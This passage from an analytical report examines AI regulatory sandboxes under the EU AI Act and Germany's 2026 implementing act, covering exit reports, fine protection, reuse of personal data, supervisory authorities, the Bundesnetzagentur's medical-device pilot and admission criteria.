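During the project, the authority advises the company on what the Act requires and helps it identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software rejected single parents more often than comparable applicants, the company would have to reduce that risk. If it couldn't do so effectively, the authority could suspend the test or end the company's participation. Data protection authorities take part when a project involves personal data, as this one would.

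At the end, the company receives an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. It can also request written proof of what it completed successfully. It may use both documents to show that the software complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain products, must take these documents positively into account to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

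Neither document is a certificate, however. Parliament's presumption of conformity would have put a participant in a much stronger position, because an authority would have had to rebut it. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) says the documents may speed up the assessment significantly, but the agency will itself run Germany's sandbox, and the gain will vary from case to case. Providers of benefit software normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so our company would mainly gain better documentation and a stronger case if an authority inspected the product later.

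### Fines, damage and personal data

A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 57 rules out fines under the AI Act for a sandbox participant that keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. A company that wants protection from data protection fines therefore needs to involve the data protection authority from the start.

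The exemption covers only administrative fines. If the housing office's test leaked a claimant's bank details and the claimant lost money, the company would still be liable under the ordinary rules on damages. As in the German trials, a participant should arrange its insurance before the test begins.

Article 59 contains the one real exception. It lets a provider in a sandbox develop a system using personal data collected for another purpose, which data protection law normally restricts. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration. The benefit software could qualify under public administration.

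The conditions are strict, and the provider has to meet all of them. It must need the data to fulfil the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. The company might, for instance, need old claims to check whether its software treats single parents fairly. The provider has to process the data in a separate, protected environment, keep logs, and delete the data when its participation ends or the retention period expires. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the claimants, and the company may not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it. The authority publishes a short summary of the project. Police and other law enforcement bodies also need a specific legal basis.

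### Exceptions and compliance

A German *Reallabor* usually depends on an exception from a rule, as the trial of the Hermes delivery robot did, whereas an AI sandbox mostly helps a provider comply with rules that still apply. The authority can't waive the requirement for human oversight or let the provider sell its software without a conformity assessment. Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, but only within the limits of the law.

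The difference arises partly because the Act does not apply to most research and testing before an AI system reaches the market, unless the provider tests in real-world conditions. A developer can try out a great deal without an exemption, but often lacks certainty about what an authority will accept later. In 2020 the Council had treated experimentation clauses and sandboxes as a pair, but the AI Act provides for sandboxes largely without experimentation clauses.

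Because AI sandboxes and *Reallabore* share a name, it is easy to miss that an AI project can pass through a sandbox without any real-world test. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* introduces sandboxes as tests in conditions as real as possible, which also describes a *Reallabor*. In an interview published by ZEVEDI, a German research centre on digitalisation, Buchheim says that the heading of the AI Act's chapter on sandboxes, "Measures in support of innovation", could be misunderstood. ZEVEDI (2026), the centre's report on a pilot project, leaves open which functions will distinguish AI sandboxes from other sandboxes.

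The appliedAI Institute's *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten?* argues that it is an error to see these sandboxes as a "compliance booster" and that they should be a strategic tool for learning. The Act names regulatory learning as one of their aims, but a provider takes part to get a product onto the market, and most of the procedure in Article 57 serves that purpose.

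Organisers have to work out which kind of sandbox they need. A company whose delivery robot uses high-risk AI may need an exemption from the traffic rules to run it on the pavement, which admission to an AI sandbox doesn't provide. It may also want advice on the AI Act, since a road permit doesn't show that the robot's software complies with the Act.

### Protection and fair competition

One objection to sandboxes is that they lower protection for the people on whom companies test their products. CIPL (2025), a think tank funded by a law firm and member companies, replies that well-run sandboxes support innovation while keeping a high standard of fundamental rights protection. The AI Act's provisions are better support for this reply than CIPL's general assurance, because the requirements for high-risk systems remain in force, the authority can stop a test, and people who suffer damage can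 still claim compensation. The weak points are the protection from fines, which removes a deterrent, and Article 59, under which people may not know that a company is reusing their data. Much of the protection therefore depends on how closely the authority supervises the tests. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identifies building up the capacity of authorities as one of the main challenges for member states.

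The objection about competition is harder to answer. Participants get an authority's advice, protection from fines and documents that count in their favour, while competitors outside the sandbox have to interpret the Act alone. Open criteria, free participation and priority for small firms make access fairer, but an authority with few staff can admit only a few projects. Publishing exit reports would spread the benefit, since competitors could read how the authority interpreted the rules, but a report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree. The authorities must publish annual reports or abstracts of them, and their usefulness to outsiders will depend on how detailed they are.

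### The amendment of 2026

The Act originally required each member state to have a national sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, and the Federal Network Agency's sandbox web page gives that date. The 2026 amendment, part of a package to simplify EU digital law, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can still meet the obligation by setting up a sandbox jointly with others or by joining an existing one that gives its companies equivalent access.

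The amendment also provides for an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It is for systems the AI Office supervises, mainly those a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The company with the housing benefit software would normally still apply to a national sandbox.

The same amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and most of these requirements would have started on the same day. The new timetable leaves four months between the deadline for opening sandboxes and the requirements for stand-alone systems, and an authority may take three months to decide on an application. A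 company that applied on the day of the deadline might have only one month in the sandbox before the requirements took effect, so member states have good reason to open their sandboxes well before then.

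## Building and running Germany's AI sandbox

The German AI implementation act, which provides for an AI sandbox, took effect on 29 July 2026. In a statement that day, Bundesnetzagentur (2026) called setting up a sandbox the core of its work to promote innovation, but did not say when it would open or how to apply. In August, Bosch Health Campus (2026) still listed the agency's sandbox among those in development. It is unclear whether the sandbox has opened since. The amended AI Act gives Germany until 2 August 2027 to open one.

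### Who supervises which systems

The act (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the default market surveillance authority for AI, though it names quite a few other bodies to fill that role instead.

| AI system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Certain systems in staff management, education and critical infrastructure | Federal Network Agency |
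| Systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Systems directly connected with the regulated business of banks and insurers | Usually BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, courts and elections | An independent chamber made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents |
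| Systems that Land and municipal bodies market or use | An authority determined by Land law |
| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority determined by Land law |

Because of this division, the authority that advises a company in the sandbox may not be the one that later inspects its product. A company with software for housing benefit claims could apply to the Federal Network Agency, but once a city's housing office uses the software, an authority of the Land supervises that use. Section 5 sets up a coordination centre at the agency but does not let it overrule other authorities. The centre helps them with complex decisions when they ask, and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector.

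Section 12 lists the agency's other tasks for promoting innovation, including general information, training and work on technical standards. Public bodies can also ask the agency whether a particular system counts as AI or as high-risk, but the federal or Land ministry in charge must first sign an agreement to cover the costs and staff posts. Section 12 provides no such individual advice for companies, so the sandbox will be their main route to official guidance on a specific product.

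### Access, personal data and tests outside the sandbox

Section 13 requires the agency to set up and run at least one AI sandbox. Other competent authorities may run their own, and the agency has to cooperate with them. Under the AI Act, only market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that assess products, count as competent, so a university or a business development agency can call its project a *KI-Reallabor* but can't offer the legal benefits of Article 57.

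Section 13 extends the AI Act's priority access to the sandbox from small and medium-sized companies to research institutions, universities and their spin-offs. To qualify, they must have a seat or branch in the EU and meet the EU's admission criteria, and giving them priority must make it easier or quicker to bring a system from an applied research project to market. Most spin-offs are small enough to have priority anyway, so the extension mainly helps the universities and institutes themselves. It does not give them free participation, which the AI Act guarantees only to small and medium-sized companies. A state university also gains little from the sandbox's protection from fines, because section 17 already rules out fines against public bodies.

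If a project reuses personal data under Article 59, the competent data protection authority assesses whether it meets the conditions. For most private companies this has been the authority of their Land, so the agency may have to work with different authorities on different projects. The digital ministry can settle further details of the sandbox by ordinance without the Bundesrat's consent, or pass that power on to the agency.

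A provider that mainly wants to test a high-risk system may not need a sandbox. Under section 14, it can submit a plan for a test in real-world conditions to the market surveillance authority, which approves the test if it meets the requirements of Article 60 of the AI Act. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days of receiving the plan, the test counts as approved. In ZEVEDI's *Was sind und was leisten KI-Reallabore?* (2025), Johannes Buchheim, a law professor who accompanied the German pilot, called such tests a very clever addition and argued that they can serve many companies, whereas a sandbox needs too much attention from officials to admit more than a few.

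The 30-day rule also carries a risk because section 14 lets a first test of high-risk AI on real people start without an official having read the plan. The Federal Experimentation Act, by contrast, allows automatic approval only for extensions. The provider still has to follow Article 60 and obtain the participants' informed consent, but an overworked authority might not check this beforehand. A provider that tests outside a sandbox also gets no exit report and no protection from fines.

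### The pilot with two medical start-ups

In May 2025, before Germany had a law on AI sandboxes, the Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry started a seven-month simulation of one with two start-ups developing medical devices. Hesse's justice ministry, the research centre hessian.AI and two other AI organisations supported the pilot. The final report, ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“*, appeared in March 2026. Hesse's digital ministry co-organised the pilot and funds ZEVEDI, so the report is closer to a participant's account than to an independent evaluation.

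The report does not name the companies, but Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) identified them in May as avisé labs GmbH and Katulu GmbH. Neither document describes what their AI systems do, so it is hard to tell how difficult the authorities' task was.

The report describes the two cases together, so it gives only an outline of each company's path. The organisers recruited both companies, and the report mentions no competition for places. For each company, the partners drew up a schedule that served in place of the sandbox plan, and the sandbox phase lasted about five months. The project leaders met regularly to compare experiences, spoke to sandbox experts and set up a round table with other German sandbox projects. They refined the main topics several times and brought in specialists from trade associations, other authorities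 and research. At the end, each company received an exit report that described the work and gave the authorities' recommendations.

Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data it could safely use under the law, so the partners ran no technical tests. They focused instead on how the AI Act overlaps with the EU's Medical Device Regulation and data protection law.

The pilot let the authorities practise planning, guidance and the exit report, but not choosing between rival applicants, supervising a test on real data or stopping a dangerous one. The exit reports probably also lack the legal weight that Article 57 gives them, because Germany had not yet named its competent authorities. ZEVEDI's report contains no staff hours or costs, so another authority can't use it to work out a budget.

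The most useful result for other companies is the roadmap the partners published on 7 May 2026. It explains which AI Act requirements a high-risk medical device must meet in addition to the Medical Device Regulation, and how the two sets of rules fit together. Providers still have to assess their own products. In the agency's announcement, Marius Khan, chief executive of avisé labs, said that the roadmap gave sound guidance and that such cooperation was essential for bringing innovations to market in high-risk fields, but he did not say how far along his own product was.

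The roadmap, Bundesnetzagentur's *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), reflects the law as of December 2025, before the EU postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products. When the roadmap came out, heise online's *Artificial intelligence in medical devices* reported that it would soon need adjusting, so a company should check it against the current AI Act.

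### Whom the sandbox should admit

ZEVEDI concludes that a sandbox will be effective only if its operator chooses cases well and does not let it become a general advice centre. An applicant should have a legal question that seriously hinders innovation, matters to other companies too, and is too fundamental for an ordinary law firm to resolve. It should bring planning documents, technical documentation and test-ready software, but the product should still be open to change. The operator should check before admission whether suitable test data exist, and may also ask for a business plan. The company's representatives need enough authority and time to take part.

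The companies in the pilot would have struggled to meet this standard because they had no usable test data. ZEVEDI suggests addressing this problem by offering different help at different stages. A young project could get a legal feasibility study, and a nearly finished product could get a final technical check. The Bundesnetzagentur also supports sorting projects by maturity, arguing that this makes supervision more efficient.

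These criteria make sense for an authority with few places, but they fit poorly with the priority for small firms. A start-up that can't afford a lawyer may have the kind of question that ZEVEDI would send elsewhere. The report also notes that some regulatory learning may require projects from larger, more experienced companies. The agency will have to decide how many places to reserve for them, and the companies it rejects will want an explanation.

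Companies often expect more from a sandbox than an authority can give. The authority can point out legal requirements and help a company reduce risks or redesign a product so that it falls into a different risk class. It can't act as the company's lawyer, and ZEVEDI recommends making this clear at the first contact. ZEVEDI also advises against a rigid procedure, because participation is voluntary and companies will stay away if the paperwork doesn't fit their case.

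In an annex, ZEVEDI says the operator should next publish its admission criteria, sort enquiries with a traffic-light system and draw up a catalogue of services for each development phase. Standard confidentiality agreements and secure data rooms would protect trade secrets, and a short anonymised summary of each case would let other companies use the results. The operator also needs reliable contacts at specialist authorities and rules for referring companies to them. For regulatory learning, ZEVEDI proposes regular briefings for decision-makers, perhaps every quarter, and indicators such as how long a case takes and how often others can reuse the guidance. The reuse indicator would be a good test of whether a sandbox helps anyone beyond its participants.

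### The procedure for a company

The latest known version of the Commission's implementing act on the sandbox procedure is a December 2025 draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (European Commission, 2025). It carries a notice that the Commission has neither adopted nor endorsed it. The Commission invited comments until 13 January 2026 in *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The draft would let authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

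The EU's data protection supervisor sent formal comments on the draft implementing act on 6 March (EDPS, 2026). The Commission had still not adopted the act by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and it is unclear whether it has done so since. The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to regulate the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination at national and EU level (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*). The draft predates this amendment, so the final rules may differ from it most on these questions.

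For now, a company has to prepare using the AI Act, section 13 and the pilot's recommendations. A university spin-off developing software that looks for tumours in X-ray images, for example, can already use the online tool of the agency's AI Service Desk to get a first estimate of the software's risk level. ZEVEDI recommends that the sandbox also offer an informal first conversation, where the company could find out whether its question is suitable. The spin-off might ask how far the documents it prepares under the Medical Device Regulation also satisfy the AI Act. That question might qualify because many other manufacturers face the same problem.

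The spin-off would then submit its project outline and technical documentation to the agency. After admission, the agency would involve the authority for medical devices and, if the software would be trained on a hospital's old images, the data protection authority. At the end, the spin-off would present its exit report and written proof to the body that assesses the device, so it should make sure early that these documents cover what that body needs.

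The spin-off should settle in writing who may see its trade secrets before it reveals them. ZEVEDI found that confidentiality was particularly important to companies in the pilot. But under section 9 of the German act, the authorities involved may exchange information, including trade secrets, where this is strictly necessary for their tasks, and may use it in their own proceedings. A confidentiality agreement probably can't override that power, so the company should ask what the agency would pass on if it found a serious fault.

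### Staff, enforcement and the Länder

The sandbox's capacity will depend on the agency's staff. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported in August that the federal government planned no further posts for the agency's work on services and platforms, despite its new tasks under the AI Act and other digital laws, and that the gap between existing posts and the calculated need had become huge. A shortage would limit the number of sandbox places and could slow the review of tests outside the sandbox, which section 14 treats as approved if the deadline is missed.

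The mix of staff matters too. Buchheim expects lawyers to play a large part in German sandboxes and worries that their caution could reduce a trial to "shadow boxing", with officials and companies exchanging spreadsheets that have little to do with the actual test. The pilot tested no software, so it does little to ease that worry. ZEVEDI says the most important resource is staff who know which authority and which expert to call, but it also considers technical AI expertise indispensable.

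The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the federal government's bill on 23 March 2026, for which the data protection commissioner submitted a written statement (BfDI, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, 2026). *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) gave 11 June as the date of the debate and vote. The basic arrangement had not changed since the digital ministry's draft of September 2025, under which the agency would run at least one sandbox and other authorities could add their own. ZEVEDI's summary of that draft mentions priority only for small companies and start-ups. It does not mention a special task for data protection authorities or automatic approval after 30 days, both of which are in the final act. However, the summary is brief, so the draft may already have contained some of these points.

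Some experts wanted more freedom for participants. The appliedAI Institute called for several levels of legal flexibility, from help with interpreting the law to experimentation clauses. Sections 12 to 14 offer guidance and supervised tests but contain no experimentation clause. Such a clause could not have relaxed the EU's rules.

The act leaves open whether Germany has one AI sandbox or several, and several public bodies are working on their own. Baden-Württemberg announced an AI sandbox for health care in July 2026. According to the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg (2026), an advisory board selects a limited number of projects twice a year for up to twelve months of regulatory support, without funding. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit (2026) was sounding out the market in May for its own health sandboxes, and the data protection commissioner has presented a "ReguLab", described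 in heise online's *Legal uncertainty costs ideas*. The exit documents and the protection from fines have their legal effect only if a sandbox falls under Article 57, so applicants should ask each operator whether its sandbox does.

Several sandboxes can specialise and stay close to local companies. But the European Parliamentary Research Service warns that if their resources are unequal, providers might deliberately choose the less strict ones. The warning concerns differences between member states, but it could equally apply between the Länder. The German act relies on cooperation and the coordination centre to prevent this. Neither ZEVEDI nor the act specifies whether the sandboxes should divide the work by function, by region or in a hierarchy.

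North Rhine-Westphalia will be the first test of this openness, as it plans to be the first Land with its own sandbox under the AI Act. This suggests that Baden-Württemberg's sandbox is of a different kind. In *Gerangel im Sandkasten*, Botta (2026) considers the plan right in principle but objects that the draft separates supervision in the sandbox from later market surveillance. He also objects that it divides data protection supervision, which he thinks has no recognisable benefit. He fears disputes over responsibilities that would produce more legal uncertainty than innovation.

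Some separation between adviser and inspector can be justified, because a company may hide a fault from an adviser who can later fine it. But a participant also needs to know that the inspecting authority will share the adviser's reading of the law, and Botta's objection is convincing on this point. It also applies to part of the federal arrangement. The Federal Network Agency can both advise on staff management software in the sandbox and inspect the finished product, but another authority will inspect the medical devices in the agency's own pilot. That authority should therefore take part from the start.
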